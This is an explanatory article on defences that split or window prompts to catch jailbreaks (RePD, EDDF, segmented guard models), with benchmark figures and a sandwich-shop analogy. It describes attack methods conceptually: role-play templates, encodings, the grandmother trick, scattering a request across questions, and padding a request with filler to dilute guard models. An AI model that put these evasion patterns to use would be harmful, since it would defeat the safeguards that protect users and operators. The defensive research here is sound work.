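# Prompt decomposition and segmentation as a defence against jailbreak attacks, and how attackers adapt

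## What it means to take a prompt apart as a defence

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse some prompts. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model give an answer that its safety rules forbid. Decomposition defences aim to stop jailbreaks by dividing a prompt into parts and examining the parts before the model answers. They are based on the idea that many jailbreaks contain a request the model would refuse if it stood alone, surrounded by text that makes refusal less likely.

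### Safety training and its limits

During pretraining, a model learns to continue text from a very large and varied collection of writing. Developers then train it to follow instructions. Safety training, usually based on ratings by people or by another model, also teaches it to refuse certain kinds of request, such as help with a crime. This changes how the model tends to respond but does not remove the underlying knowledge, so a different wording can still bring it out.

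Most developers put other safeguards around the trained model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, lists input and output filters, and monitors that read a model's reasoning before it answers. Such a filter is often a guard model, a separate model that classifies prompts or answers as safe or unsafe.

### One recipe, four ways of asking

A harmless example can stand in for the dangerous ones. A sandwich shop runs a chatbot that takes orders and answers questions about the menu, and the shop has trained it never to reveal the recipe for the house sauce. In this example, "harmful" means only "forbidden by the shop".

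A customer who asks for the recipe outright gets a polite refusal.

Another customer asks for a short play in which a retiring cook hands over the kitchen to an apprentice and, in the second scene, explains how to make the house sauce. The chatbot has learned to write plays, and it writes this one, including the recipe. The request for the recipe is the payload, the forbidden request in a jailbreak prompt, and the play is the template, the part of the prompt that disguises it.

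Someone can also scatter the request through one long message. A question about ingredients follows a compliment on the bread, a question about quantities follows one about parking, and a question about the order of mixing comes near the end. Only the message as a whole amounts to a request for the recipe.

The most patient customer spreads questions over a week instead of sending such a message. On Monday the customer asks whether the sauce contains celery, citing an allergy. Later in the week, the customer asks whether the sharpness is vinegar or lemon, and how long the sauce keeps in a fridge. A helpful shop assistant would answer every question, and the customer works out the recipe at home from the answers.

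Researchers use different terms for the play-script case. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) writes a malicious prompt as *e* ‖ *p*, an "exploit" *e* joined to a payload *p*, where the exploit is another name for the template. This formula fits a play script with the request pasted in better than it fits an encoded request. *RePD* (Wang, Liu and Xiao, 2024) separates embedding templates, which leave the payload legible somewhere inside the prompt, from encoding templates, which rewrite the payload in a cipher, a file format or another language. A defender can cut the payload out of an embedding template, but an encoding template has to be decoded before there is a legible payload to remove.

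### Why a disguised request can succeed

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, traced the problem to two failures of safety training, one of which they called competing objectives. A model learns to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can set refusal against the other two. In the play-script case, the chatbot can either write the scene properly or withhold the recipe, and its extensive training in writing scenes makes the first more likely.

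The other failure that Wei and colleagues describe, mismatched generalisation, occurs because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training. A model may therefore read an obscure encoding quite well without having been trained to refuse requests written in it. Attacks built on the two failures succeeded on more than 96% of the prompts that Wei and colleagues tested, against models that included GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) repeats this diagnosis and adds that safety training is prone to overfit to the patterns in its limited data.

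Decomposition defences depend heavily on whether models refuse the payload once the template is gone. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind FAR.AI's ranking, provides the best recent evidence. The researchers sent 360 undisguised harmful requests about weapons and cyberattacks to four leading models, ten times each. Only 17 of the 1,440 pairings of a request with a model produced a harmful answer even once, and 15 of those involved Grok 4.5. The researchers also had each model label the requests as harmful or safe. All but one of the 1,440 labels were "harmful", although the count includes cases where a safeguard blocked the labelling query.

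An experienced tester then assembled 500 combinations of mostly public techniques for disguising the requests. A combination counted as working if it obtained harmful answers to more than three quarters of the requests in at least one subject area. By that measure, 385 worked on Grok 4.5 and 231 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both models could classify the requests correctly and refused them when they were undisguised, so almost all of their weakness was in handling disguised requests.

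None of the combinations worked on the other two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. However, Timm and colleagues tested only fixed prompts, not attacks that adapt to the model's replies. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* describes a broadly effective jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. Half a year before the FAR.AI test, Davies (2025), a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, reported in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that every frontier system tested had been jailbroken, though the time needed had risen from ten minutes to seven hours for some models.

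*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) examines what happens inside a model when a role-play jailbreak works, using four small open models whose internal calculations anyone can inspect. Depending on the model, they refused between 41.0% and 99.4% of plain requests but only between 0% and 10.4% of requests disguised as role-play, averaged over four templates. In three of the models, the disguised version also dropped a standard opening instruction, so the template may not account for the whole drop in refusals. The researchers paired every harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and used the difference between the numbers each produced inside the model as an internal marker of harm.

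In three of the models, when a disguise succeeded, roughly 75–80% of that mark survived at the words of the request, but only 9–14% survived at the point where the answer begins. When the model refused despite the disguise, 26–30% survived there. Adding the missing difference back restored refusal, every time in the best settings, so the link is more than a correlation. However, a related edit raised refusals of *harmless* requests by 33.5 percentage points in one model and 87.4 in another.

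Decomposition is also limited by how often the model refuses plain harmful requests. In the plain-request figures, the lowest refusal rate was only 41%. A defence that recovered every payload perfectly but left the decision to that model could still let more than half of them through.

Not all disguises work the way role-play does. *HARC* (2026) compares three attacks by their effect on two internal signals, one for harmfulness and one for refusal. DAN, a well-known role-play prompt, weakened the refusal signal and left the harmfulness signal intact. PAIR, an attack described below, did the reverse, and requests disguised as computer code weakened both. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, likewise argue that different strategies may act on different internal concepts, and that one strategy may work for some subjects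 and fail for others. This is a reason for a defence to work on the prompt instead of on any one internal signal, because the prompt must contain the payload for the model to answer it, whatever the mechanism.

### The attacks that most studies use

A handful of attacks recur in the experiments on decomposition defences.

- GCG adds a string of characters, usually gibberish, that an automated search has found to weaken refusal.
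- AutoDAN places an automatically generated role-play story before the request.
- PAIR has one language model write a jailbreak and revise it over several rounds in the light of the target's replies.
- DeepInception sets the request inside imaginary scenes nested within one another, as *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* (2026) describes it.
- Base64 encoding rewrites the request in a standard code for turning computer data into plain characters.

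GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR all search for prompts that jailbreak a model, and an attacker can run that search with the defence switched on. The result is an adaptive attack, one designed or optimised against the particular defence it faces. A defence that does well against existing GCG strings may do much worse against strings tuned to get past it.

### Two opposite uses of one word

In this literature, "decomposition" can mean either a defender splitting up a prompt to expose a request inside it or an attacker splitting up a goal to hide it. The customer with the allergy question is carrying out a decomposition attack, which means splitting a harmful goal into requests that each look permissible and combining the answers.

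The scattered message falls between these cases. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) observe in *DoubtProbe* that many jailbreaks keep the harmful goal and merely reorganise the information needed to express it, sometimes by breaking it up within a single prompt. The defender then has all the necessary information in one place, but can still miss the harmful request by cutting the prompt into short pieces and judging each alone. The pieces might be questions about ingredients, quantities and mixing, each innocent by itself. Dividing a prompt helps when one part contains the whole forbidden request, but when the request exists only in the relation between parts, the defence must also recombine them.

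If an attacker spreads a harmful request across separate questions over a week, no single prompt contains it, so a defence that examines one prompt at a time cannot find it, however well it splits each prompt.

### Three choices in every decomposition defence

The designer of such a defence has to decide what counts as a part, what to do with each part, and how to use the parts to reach a decision about the prompt. Published defences differ mainly in these choices.

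Four units are in use. The play-script prompt shows how differently they divide the same text:

| Unit of division | Parts of the play-script prompt |
|---|---|
| Template and payload | The retiring cook, the apprentice and the scene; the request for the recipe |
| Segment: a stretch of consecutive text, cut without regard to meaning | The first forty words, the next forty, and so on, even if a cut falls in the middle of the request |
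| Intent: a short statement of one thing the prompt asks for | "Write a play about a kitchen"; "give the recipe of the house sauce" |
| Component of a numerical representation | The portion of the prompt's numbers associated with forbidden requests; the remainder |

A language model converts text into long lists of numbers before doing anything else with it. The defences in the last row separate the prompt using those lists instead of the words.

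Splitting a prompt into segments takes little computation and does not require interpreting the text, so the wording of a jailbreak template cannot prevent it. Extracting the payload or the intents requires a model that can recognise them despite the disguise, and that model can itself be deceived. Yin and colleagues raise this objection to defences that judge a prompt's meaning directly, because the decision depends on the same interpretation that the attacker is trying to manipulate.

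The obvious way to handle each part is to send it to a guard model, but there are other options. Wang and colleagues have the protected model state the question it has found before answering, so that its ordinary safety training can act on a forbidden question once it is stated openly. Piet and colleagues test the template by joining the suspected disguise to other questions already known to be harmful and checking whether a model starts answering them. In the shop example, the tester would keep the retiring cook but ask for the alarm code instead of the sauce. Yin and colleagues extract a structured outline of the request, rebuild the request from the outline alone, and look for anything missing from the rebuilt version.

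The verdicts on the parts have to be combined into one decision. Many designs follow the act-on-any rule, which blocks a whole prompt if any part is judged harmful. This helps against an attacker who surrounds one forbidden request with pages of padding, because harmless parts cannot cancel a harmful verdict. But the rule also accumulates mistakes. If a guard model wrongly flags a harmless part with probability *f*, and its errors on different parts are independent, the rule blocks a harmless prompt with *k* parts with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*. For *f* = 1% and ten parts, that is about 9.6%. Real errors are seldom independent, so the true figure will differ, but long harmless prompts are still more likely to be blocked than short ones. A designer can instead combine the evidence from the parts with a separate judgement of the undivided prompt, as Yin and colleagues do.

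### Measuring success and its cost

Two numbers describe how well a defence works. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts that get a harmful answer. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless prompts that the defence blocks.

Suppose the sandwich shop tries 200 jailbreak prompts on its chatbot and 120 of them obtain the recipe, so the ASR is 60%. The shop installs a decomposition defence and repeats the test. This time 10 prompts succeed, so the ASR falls to 5%. The shop then sends 1,000 ordinary messages about opening hours and sandwiches, and the defence blocks 30 of them, so the FPR is 3%.

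Neither number means much alone. A chatbot that refused everybody would have an ASR of zero but an FPR of 100%, which is why Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), the launch article for an index of model safety, combines refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones in a single score. An FPR of 3% is also high when attacks are rare. If one message in a thousand is a jailbreak attempt, then among 100,000 messages the shop's defence prevents about 55 leaks and turns away nearly 3,000 ordinary customers. Piet and colleagues, who want a detector fit for real traffic, report results at an FPR of 0.1%, which would reduce the number of customers turned away to about 100.

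An ASR also depends on how a study judges whether an answer is harmful. Wang and colleagues first search the answers for typical refusal phrases, then have GPT-4 judge the rest. Timm and colleagues use three automated scores and count an attack as successful only if all three pass a threshold. When they compared this method with human labels on 600 answers, it counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the real successes. With those error rates, an attack that worked 40% of the time would have a measured ASR of about 32%.

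## Separating the disguise from the question with retrieved examples

RePD (retrieval-based prompt decomposition) teaches a model to separate a jailbreak into its parts by showing it another jailbreak that has already been separated. Wang and colleagues designed it for a defender who has collected many jailbreak templates and can often find one that resembles the incoming prompt. The example uses that template and is added to the prompt, so the model needs no further training.

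### One worked example for each prompt

The defence starts with a database of 74 templates. Wang and colleagues copied 72 of them from Jailbreak Chat, a website of jailbreak prompts that has since gone offline. These 72 are embedding templates, which leave a gap for the attacker's question. The other two cover encodings, one for Base64 and one for translation into another language.

When a prompt arrives, RePD looks for the most similar template. It uses CLIP, a model that turns text or images into lists of numbers, to produce a list *a* for the prompt and a list *b* for each template. It then compares them by cosine similarity:

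cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

The score is close to 1 when the two lists point in nearly the same direction, which usually means that the texts are similar. RePD takes the template with the highest score, however low, so even a question about opening hours is paired with a jailbreak template.

RePD next draws a question at random from a second database and writes it into the gap. This produces a complete jailbreak prompt to use as an example, and its division into template and question is already known because RePD assembled it from those two parts. Finally, RePD places the user's prompt inside an instruction to divide it into a template and a question or request, as in the example. The model must begin its response by stating the user's question and only then reply, refusing if the reply would be harmful.

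Suppose the sandwich shop's database contains a template in which a food historian interviews an old chef and asks him one question, which is left blank. A customer sends the play about the retiring cook. The search returns the interview as the nearest match, and RePD fills the blank with a different forbidden question, such as what the staff door code is. RePD then shows the chatbot the interview split into the historian's conversation and the request for the code, and the chatbot has to split the play the same way. If it succeeds, it first states that the customer wants the house sauce recipe, then refuses.

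The role-play experiments by Chowdhury and colleagues suggest why restating the question might help. In three models, the internal marker of harm had faded by the time the answer began, and a restatement puts the request directly before the answer. The restatement also occupies the opening of the response, which some templates are designed to control.

The random question in the example is itself harmful. *Evaluating Multi-Agent Defences Against Jailbreaking Attacks on Large Language Models* (Wit and Pang, 2025) describes it as benign in its summary of RePD, but the published instruction calls for a harmful request. Every prompt therefore reaches the model beside a complete jailbreak, even when the user's question is harmless. A harmless sample question might cause fewer needless refusals, or it might make the example less useful. Wang and colleagues did not compare the two.

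The worked example also makes prompts longer, since the retrieved template appears in it twice, once with the question filled in and once without. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the extra computation and suggest that a less computationally demanding filter could let apparently harmless prompts skip RePD. This would avoid most of the extra computation, but a harmful prompt disguised well enough to pass the filter would also skip RePD.

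### Giving the two tasks to two models

In RePD, one model both extracts the question and answers it, so the disguise stays in its context throughout. RePD-M, the multi-agent version, has one model extract the question and another answer it. In the shop example, the first model reads the play and passes on a plain request for the sauce recipe, so the second model receives the request without the cook or the apprentice.

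This arrangement also changes the consequences of a mistake. Suppose the first model misreads the play as a question about how long a kitchen apprenticeship lasts. In RePD, the same model writes the reply with the play still in its context, so it may write the scene with the recipe. In RePD-M, the second model answers the question about apprenticeships, so the customer gets a useless reply but no recipe. A leak usually requires the first model to pass on the disguise together with the request, or the second model to answer the request even when it is stated plainly.

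This protection may give harmless users worse answers. Someone who asks for a comic sketch in which a baker explains kneading could receive kneading instructions and no sketch. Wang and colleagues counted refusals of harmless questions but did not measure whether the answers kept the form the user had asked for.

Adding models does not always make a system safer, either. Wit and Pang tested AutoDefense, in which one or more models check a finished answer and decide whether to release it. For one jailbreak template, a single model approved 6 of 215 harmful answers. Two models dividing the work approved 82, and three approved 139. Over the same steps, the number of harmless answers wrongly blocked fell from 110 of 175 to 19. GPT-4.1 supplied the labels, so some disputed cases, such as a list of programming languages common in malware, may be matters of judgement.

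Wit and Pang suggest that dividing the task can leave each model unaware of the whole. RePD-M divides a different task, but its second model also works without the original context. Leaving out that context helps if it is mostly disguise but hurts if it carries part of the meaning.

### Results on the main tests

The Wang and colleagues preprint covers six models from the Vicuna and Llama-2 families. The published version adds models from the Qwen-2 and Llama-3 families, for a total of eleven. The harmful questions came from ToxicChat, a collection of real user prompts that annotators had labelled for toxicity. The attacks were a mixture:

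- the automated attacks GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and TAP, a relative of PAIR
- Base64 encoding and translation into languages such as Swedish and Chinese
- fixed templates, again from Jailbreak Chat

Wang and colleagues used GPT-4 and a search for refusal phrases to determine which attacks had succeeded. They report higher attack success rates in the published paper than in the preprint and do not explain the change.

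| ASR | RePD, preprint | RePD, published | RePD-M, preprint | RePD-M, published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 26% | 33% | 6% | 8% |
| Llama-2-7B | 13% | 23% | 1% | 2% |

RePD-M performs much better than RePD in both versions of the paper. In the published table, it has the lower ASR on all eleven models, averaging about 5% against 17% for RePD. However, it takes 104% more time on average than the single-model version.

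Wang and colleagues also tried three simpler defences. The best of these on Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B was having GPT reword the prompt, which left ASRs of 63% and 39% respectively. However, the table has no figures for undefended models, so readers can't use it to check the 87.2% reduction in ASR reported in the introduction.

Larger models were better at the task. With RePD, the ASR fell from 33% on the smallest Vicuna model to 13% on the largest, and from 23% to 5% in the Llama-2 family. Wang and colleagues attribute this to larger models being better at both separating the question and recognising it as harmful. The ASR alone doesn't measure these abilities separately, because an attack can succeed either when the model misses the payload or when it states the payload correctly and answers it anyway.

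RePD's advantage over the simpler defences also varied with the kind of attack. All the defences worked well against the fixed embedding templates, and Wang and colleagues attribute this to the weakness of such attacks. RePD did much better than the others against encodings and automatically generated prompts, even though its database consists almost entirely of fixed templates. The instruction to find and restate the question may therefore matter more than the retrieved example.

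### False positives on very simple questions

To measure the false positive rate, Wang and colleagues had ChatGPT-4 write 200 benign questions on subjects such as geography, history and everyday life. Each question had to be one sentence long and have a clear purpose. In the published results, RePD wrongly refused 5% of them on Vicuna-7B and 3% on Llama-2-7B, while RePD-M refused 1% on Vicuna-7B and none on Llama-2-7B.

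Such questions give the defence little opportunity to make mistakes, because they contain no role-play, long document or template to remove. A fair test of the shop's chatbot would include harmless plays about cooks, because these are the messages most likely to resemble the retrieved jailbreaks. The sample is also small, so even zero refusals among 200 questions is compatible with a true refusal rate of about 1.5%.

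The introduction to the published paper gives an average FPR of 8.2%, but the table's figures for the eleven models average about 4% for RePD and 2% for RePD-M. Only Qwen-2-1.5B, the smallest model, exceeds 8.2%, with 15% under RePD and 12% under RePD-M. The 8.2% figure may come from an earlier experiment or a different set of prompts. Either way, the table is the better guide because readers can check it model by model.

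### What the retrieved example adds

Wang and colleagues tested how much retrieval contributes by removing it. The reduced version tells the model to find the real question, state it and refuse if necessary, which amounts to intent extraction without an example. According to their table, the ASR on Vicuna-7B was 34% without the retrieved example and 12% with it. On Llama-2-7B, adding the example lowered the ASR from 22% to 6%. Retrieval lowered the ASR on all eleven models, from an average of 18% to 6%.

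The discussion beside the table gives different numbers, with retrieval reducing the ASR from 54% to 31% for Vicuna and from 45% to 25% for Llama-2. No Vicuna or Llama-2 model in the table has an ASR above 34%, with or without retrieval, so 54% and 45% cannot be averages of the table's values. The discussion also reports that retrieval lowers the FPR for these two families, but in the table the FPR rises for three of their six models, stays the same for two and falls for one.

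A further, more serious mismatch affects the estimate of how much retrieval helps. In the ablation table, RePD with retrieval has an ASR of 12% on Vicuna-7B, but in the main results the same defence on the same model has an ASR of 33%, almost exactly the figure for the version without retrieval. Llama-2-7B shows the same pattern, with 23% in the main results, compared with 22% without retrieval and 6% with it in the ablation. Perhaps the two experiments used different mixtures of attacks. All the comparisons favour retrieval, so it probably helps, but how much is uncertain.

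Wang and colleagues also attacked RePD and RePD-M with templates missing from the database, to test whether the defences work against new ones. The ASR rose slightly but stayed below 15%. They conclude that separating the question protects the model by itself, and that a matching example adds to the protection. The ablation results point in the same direction.

The unseen templates must have been relatively easy, though, since 15% is less than half of RePD's overall ASR on Vicuna-7B. Wang and colleagues do not say which templates they left out or how much these differed from the ones they kept. Many role-play prompts are close variants of one another, so a template left out of the database may closely resemble one still in it.

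### When there is no payload to extract

RePD relies on the assumption that a jailbreak is a template around an intact question. This fits fixed role-play prompts well, because their users paste a question into a gap in the template. It also fits GCG, which leaves the question in plain words, and encodings once the model has decoded them.

Research on models' internal calculations gives some indirect support for separating the disguise from the question. *JBSHIELD* reports that models detect harmful content in jailbreak prompts as well as in plain harmful requests, but that jailbreaks also activate a second group of concepts that change the output from refusal to compliance. The request and the disguise therefore seem to have partly separate effects inside the model. A newer defence, *InDe-LLM*, also assumes that a jailbreak contains a harmful intention within a benign context, but it separates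 the two in the model's internal values rather than in the wording of the prompt.

Even if the disguise and the question have separate effects inside the model, it may not be possible to separate them in the text. After several rounds of PAIR, for example, the request may be so mixed into the story that there is no clear boundary between them, and the prompt may have no template that a defender could extract and reuse.

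Some jailbreaks contain no explicit request for the forbidden information. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface-Level Patterns*, illustrate this with a well-known example from 2023. In a version set in a sandwich shop, a customer asks the chatbot to play a late grandmother who used to recite the house sauce recipe at bedtime, then tells her how tired they are. The only explicit request is to play a grandmother, so a defence that restates it accurately will find nothing forbidden. To catch the attack, the model has to infer what the grandmother is supposed to say next and write that down as a request, even though the prompt doesn't contain one for it.

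The harm can also lie in what looks like the template. In another example from Xiang and colleagues, the user asks the model to act as a celebrated crime expert and write a report on a particular district, opening with a sentence that accuses everyone living there of gang violence. A request for a report on crime is acceptable by itself, so if the defence discards the role and the prescribed opening as disguise, it also discards the evidence of harm.

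RePD-M would probably handle this case better than RePD, because its second model would receive only the request for a report and might write a decent one. In the single-model version, the offensive opening stays in the prompt after the model has judged the request harmless. A defence that relies on the premise can therefore still work when the premise is wrong, provided that the answering model receives only the part that the defence has examined.

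### EDDF: retrieving the strategy instead of the wording

Xiang and colleagues argue that existing defences focus too much on the surface of a jailbreak. An attacker can replace the cook with a ship's captain and the play with a radio drama, and the new prompt will share few words with the original but use the same underlying trick. Their defence, EDDF (Essence-Driven Defense Framework), retrieves known attacks that use the same trick, which they call the attack's "essence".

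EDDF prepares its database in advance. For each known jailbreak, a language model lists the strategies in the prompt, such as a fictional scene or an appeal to a worthy purpose, and combines them into a summary of at most 150 characters. A language model then checks the summaries and rejects any that contain a refusal, name strategies absent from the prompt, don't follow from the listed strategies, or describe the harmful subject instead of the general method. EDDF converts each remaining summary into a list of numbers and stores it.

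EDDF summarises and converts a new prompt in the same way, then compares the summary with the stored ones by cosine similarity. If at least one scores above 0.5, EDDF retrieves the five closest summaries together with their original jailbreak prompts. A language model receives these examples, the user's prompt and its summary, and has to identify the real question behind the disguise and decide whether it is harmful. If no stored summary is close enough, EDDF classifies the prompt directly.

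For the play about the retiring cook, the summary might read "uses a fictional scene and a character's expertise to obtain protected information". The radio drama and a harmless sketch about kneading dough would get almost the same summary. The final judgement has to tell them apart, so Xiang and colleagues instruct the judging model not to condemn a prompt merely because it shares a strategy with known attacks.

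EDDF therefore replaces only part of the premise behind RePD. Its search no longer requires a familiar template, but its judge still looks for an underlying question. The judge has more freedom than RePD's model because it can consider the whole prompt and does not have to begin its answer with a cleanly extracted request. EDDF also blocks the prompt before the protected model sees it.

### EDDF's results

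Xiang and colleagues built the database from jailbreaks collected from the internet and from human testers. They then applied eight attack methods, including ciphers, translation, nested stories and computer code, to turn these originals into variants that looked very different. Success was again judged using refusal phrases and GPT-4. With their defence on the commercial model Qwen-Plus, the ASR was 5.82% for the original jailbreaks and 5.71% for the variants. The next-best defence against the variants, which was based on intention analysis, had an ASR of 25.41%.

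EDDF's low FPR of 2.18% comes from a much harder test than RePD's one-sentence questions. Some of the harmless prompts were questions that sound alarming, like asking how to "kill" a computer process. Others were ordinary instructions that the researchers had disguised with jailbreak strategies, which is like testing the shop's chatbot on harmless plays. The papers don't directly compare the two defences, since Xiang and colleagues did not include RePD among the seven defences they compared with EDDF.

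They did, however, remove parts of EDDF one at a time, which is the best available test of whether strategies make better search keys than wording:

| Version of EDDF | ASR on the variants | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 5.71% | 2.18% |
| Stores whole jailbreaks but summarises the user's prompt | 15.24% | 10.8% |
| Stores summaries but searches with the user's whole prompt | 21.66% | 9.40% |
| Compares whole prompts with whole jailbreaks | 21.55% | 22.07% |
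| Blocks any close match, without a final judgement | 35.41% | 36.29% |

Comparing whole prompts, as RePD does, raised the ASR almost fourfold and the FPR tenfold. Removing the final judgement was even worse. A prompt's strategy is evidently useful for finding relevant examples but a poor basis for deciding whether the prompt is harmful, since novelists and attackers both use fictional scenes.

The judgement needs a capable model. With Llama-3.1-8B, the ASR rose to 25.93% and the FPR to 17.17%. Xiang and colleagues reduced these to 14.12% and 6.12% by running the summary and the judgement five times each and choosing among the results, which took considerably more computation. GPT-4o performed about as well as Qwen-Plus, with an ASR of 3.15% and an FPR of 3.08%.

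EDDF's headline figures also come from its best settings, which were five retrieved examples and a similarity threshold of 0.5. Retrieving three, seven or ten examples raised the ASR to between 9% and 10%, and the FPR to between 7% and 11%. Thresholds of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7 gave ASRs of 10–12%. Xiang and colleagues explain that a lower threshold should reduce the ASR, but the ASR at 0.4 was nearly double that at 0.5. The sharp optimum at 0.5 may partly reflect chance, and they do not report using a separate set of prompts to choose the settings. A cautious estimate for new traffic of the same kind would be an ASR closer to 10%.

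They also tested EDDF against two attacks that revise their prompts automatically, PAIR and GPTFuzzer, with Vicuna-7B as the protected model. Neither attack succeeded. The GPTFuzzer result is more informative because that attack succeeded 98% of the time against the undefended model, compared with 12% for PAIR.

Xiang and colleagues concede that EDDF cannot defend against attacks whose essence is missing from its database, and recommend adding new strategies as they appear. Their tests did not measure this weakness separately, since they made the variants from the same jailbreaks they had used to build the database. In *Beyond Surface-Level Detection*, Pu, Li and colleagues look for the basic manipulations that conceal a harmful intent, which are smaller units than whole strategies. If new attacks mostly recombine old manipulations, a defence could recognise those manipulations without having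 seen the combination.

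## Cutting a prompt into segments and judging each one

RePD and EDDF both need a collection of known jailbreaks. A defender without one can still cut a prompt into segments, have a guard model judge each segment separately, and apply the act-on-any rule to the verdicts.

Segmenting is sometimes necessary because a guard model can't read a long prompt all at once. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* reads at most 512 tokens at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), so Meta recommends splitting longer prompts into segments and scanning them in parallel. SAID, a defence that extracts intents, also segments long prompts. Segmenting can also help when the guard model can read the whole prompt at once.

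### Why a short passage escapes a single reading

Suppose a customer pastes a long history of the sandwich into a sandwich shop's chatbot, with a request for the house sauce recipe in the middle. A guard model may pass the whole message even though it would flag the request if it were sent alone.

In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) measured how often this happens. They took texts that earlier benchmarks had labelled harmful or safe, surrounded each with harmless Wikipedia passages, and gave the result to guard models in 15 configurations. As the total length grew from 256 to 32,768 words, recall, the share of harmful texts that a guard model flags, fell by 50 percentage points on average. WildGuard's recall fell from 86% to almost zero, while GPT-OSS-SafeGuard's fell only from 84% to 69%. Average accuracy on the safe texts barely changed.

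Length explains only part of the drop. When Chen and colleagues filled the prompt with copies of the harmful text, recall fell from 85% to 68%. With Wikipedia text as the filler, it fell from 76% to 25%, so the main problem is that harmless text dilutes the harmful text. In six of the guard models, the researchers also measured attention, the weights that determine how strongly each token influences the verdict. From the shortest prompts to the longest, the share of attention on the harmful text fell by a factor of three to five, and the model's internal preference for "unsafe" over "safe" also weakened. When the researchers hid everything except the harmful text from the guard models, recall on long prompts rose from 48% to 70%.

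Cutting the prompt into segments reduces the dilution of harmful text, even when its location is unknown. A 20-word request makes up 0.06% of a 32,768-word prompt but about 16% of a 128-word segment. Chen and colleagues tested this with non-overlapping segments and the act-on-any rule. They scored the results by F1, which is high only when both recall and precision (the share of flagged texts that are harmful) are high.

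| Length of the prompt | F1, one reading | F1, 128-word segments |
|---|---|---|
| 256 words | 82.7 | 81.9 |
| 1,024 words | 73.8 | 79.9 |
| 4,096 words | 59.8 | 79.8 |
| 32,768 words | 40.2 | 77.4 |

Segmenting makes a large difference for long prompts but slightly lowers the score for short ones. The small loss at 256 words may not come from the cutting, because 512-word segments should leave such a prompt whole, yet the score with them was 81.7.

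Segmentation gave less complete protection in another experiment. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) asked chatbots to translate 94 hateful texts while a separate safeguard screened the input. When Llama Guard 2 screened the hateful texts alone, no harmful translation got through. The researchers then placed each text second in a row of four passages, with three harmless pieces from news sites, and GPT-3.5 Turbo produced a harmful translation 87% of the time. When the same input was screened in chunks of at most 300 words, more than 14% still got through. With OpenAI's Moderation API screening the chunks, less than 1.1% got through, so the choice of safeguard matters at least as much as the segmentation.

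The position of the cuts may explain some of the remaining leaks. The news passage before the hateful text was 250 to 350 words long, so a cut after 300 words could split the hateful text into two less recognisable fragments.

### How much the windows have to overlap

Overlapping segments, usually called windows, reduce this risk. Let each window hold *L* tokens, and let each one start *s* tokens after the one before. Now take any passage in the prompt. The last window to start at or before the passage's first token starts at most *s* − 1 tokens earlier, because otherwise another window would have started in between. That window still has at least *L* − (*s* − 1) tokens left when the passage begins. Any passage of up to

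*L* − *s* + 1

tokens therefore lies whole in some window, wherever it falls in the prompt.

With windows of 512 tokens and a step of 256, any passage of up to 257 tokens is guaranteed to fit entirely within one window. A passage of 258 tokens may not, because it can start one token before the next window begins and end one token after the current one ends.

More overlap means more windows. A prompt of *n* tokens, if longer than one window, needs (*n* − *L*)/*s* windows, rounded up, plus one. For a prompt of 10,000 tokens and windows of 512:

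| Step | Longest passage sure to lie whole in a window | Windows to judge |
|---|---|---|
| 512 (no overlap) | 1 token | 20 |
| 256 | 257 tokens | 39 |
| 128 | 385 tokens | 76 |
| 64 | 449 tokens | 150 |

Halving the step once roughly doubles the work and provides more than half of the coverage that any step could give. Each further halving doubles the work again for a smaller gain.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report on a family of guard models from the company Astroware AI, also describes a step of half a window. In its example, windows of 4,096 tokens with a step of 2,048 cover a 10,000-token input in about four readings. By the same formula, at least one window would contain the whole of any passage of up to 2,049 tokens. Larger windows need fewer readings, but a one-line request is a much smaller part of a 4,096-token window than of a 512-token one, so some of the dilution returns.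 The formula guarantees only that the guard model will receive the whole passage in one window, not that it will flag it.

### How false alarms add up

Under the act-on-any rule, the FPR rises with the number of segments. If the guard model wrongly flags each harmless segment with probability *p*, independently of the others, a harmless prompt with *k* segments has an FPR of 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. An error rate of 0.5% per segment gives a 20-segment prompt an FPR of about 9.5%. To keep that prompt's FPR at the 0.1% that Piet and colleagues want for real traffic, the guard model could wrongly flag only about one in 20,000 harmless segments.

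A harmless crime novel may trigger several false alarms in one prompt, and overlapping windows share much of their text, so the errors may not be independent. Even so, the prompt's FPR lies between *p* and *kp*. In this example, it would be 0.5% if all the errors fell on the same few prompts and 10% if no prompt contained more than one. Assuming independence gives an estimate near the top of that range.

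Current guard models often have false positive rates far above 0.5%. The smaller model in *HaloGuard 1.0* averaged 4.3% on seven benchmarks. If errors were independent, that rate would block 58% of harmless prompts with 20 segments. The rate on ordinary paragraphs should be much lower, because benchmarks include many prompts that only sound dangerous, but a guard model that does reasonably well on whole prompts can still be unusable on segments.

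A designer could require two alarms before blocking a prompt. If each of 20 segments had an independent 0.5% chance of a false alarm, this would reduce the prompt's false positive rate to about 0.4%. But it would also let through the customer who puts a single plain request for the recipe in one segment of a long message, which is the case that segmenting is supposed to catch. A less drastic option is to respond to one alarm by checking the segment again with the surrounding text restored.

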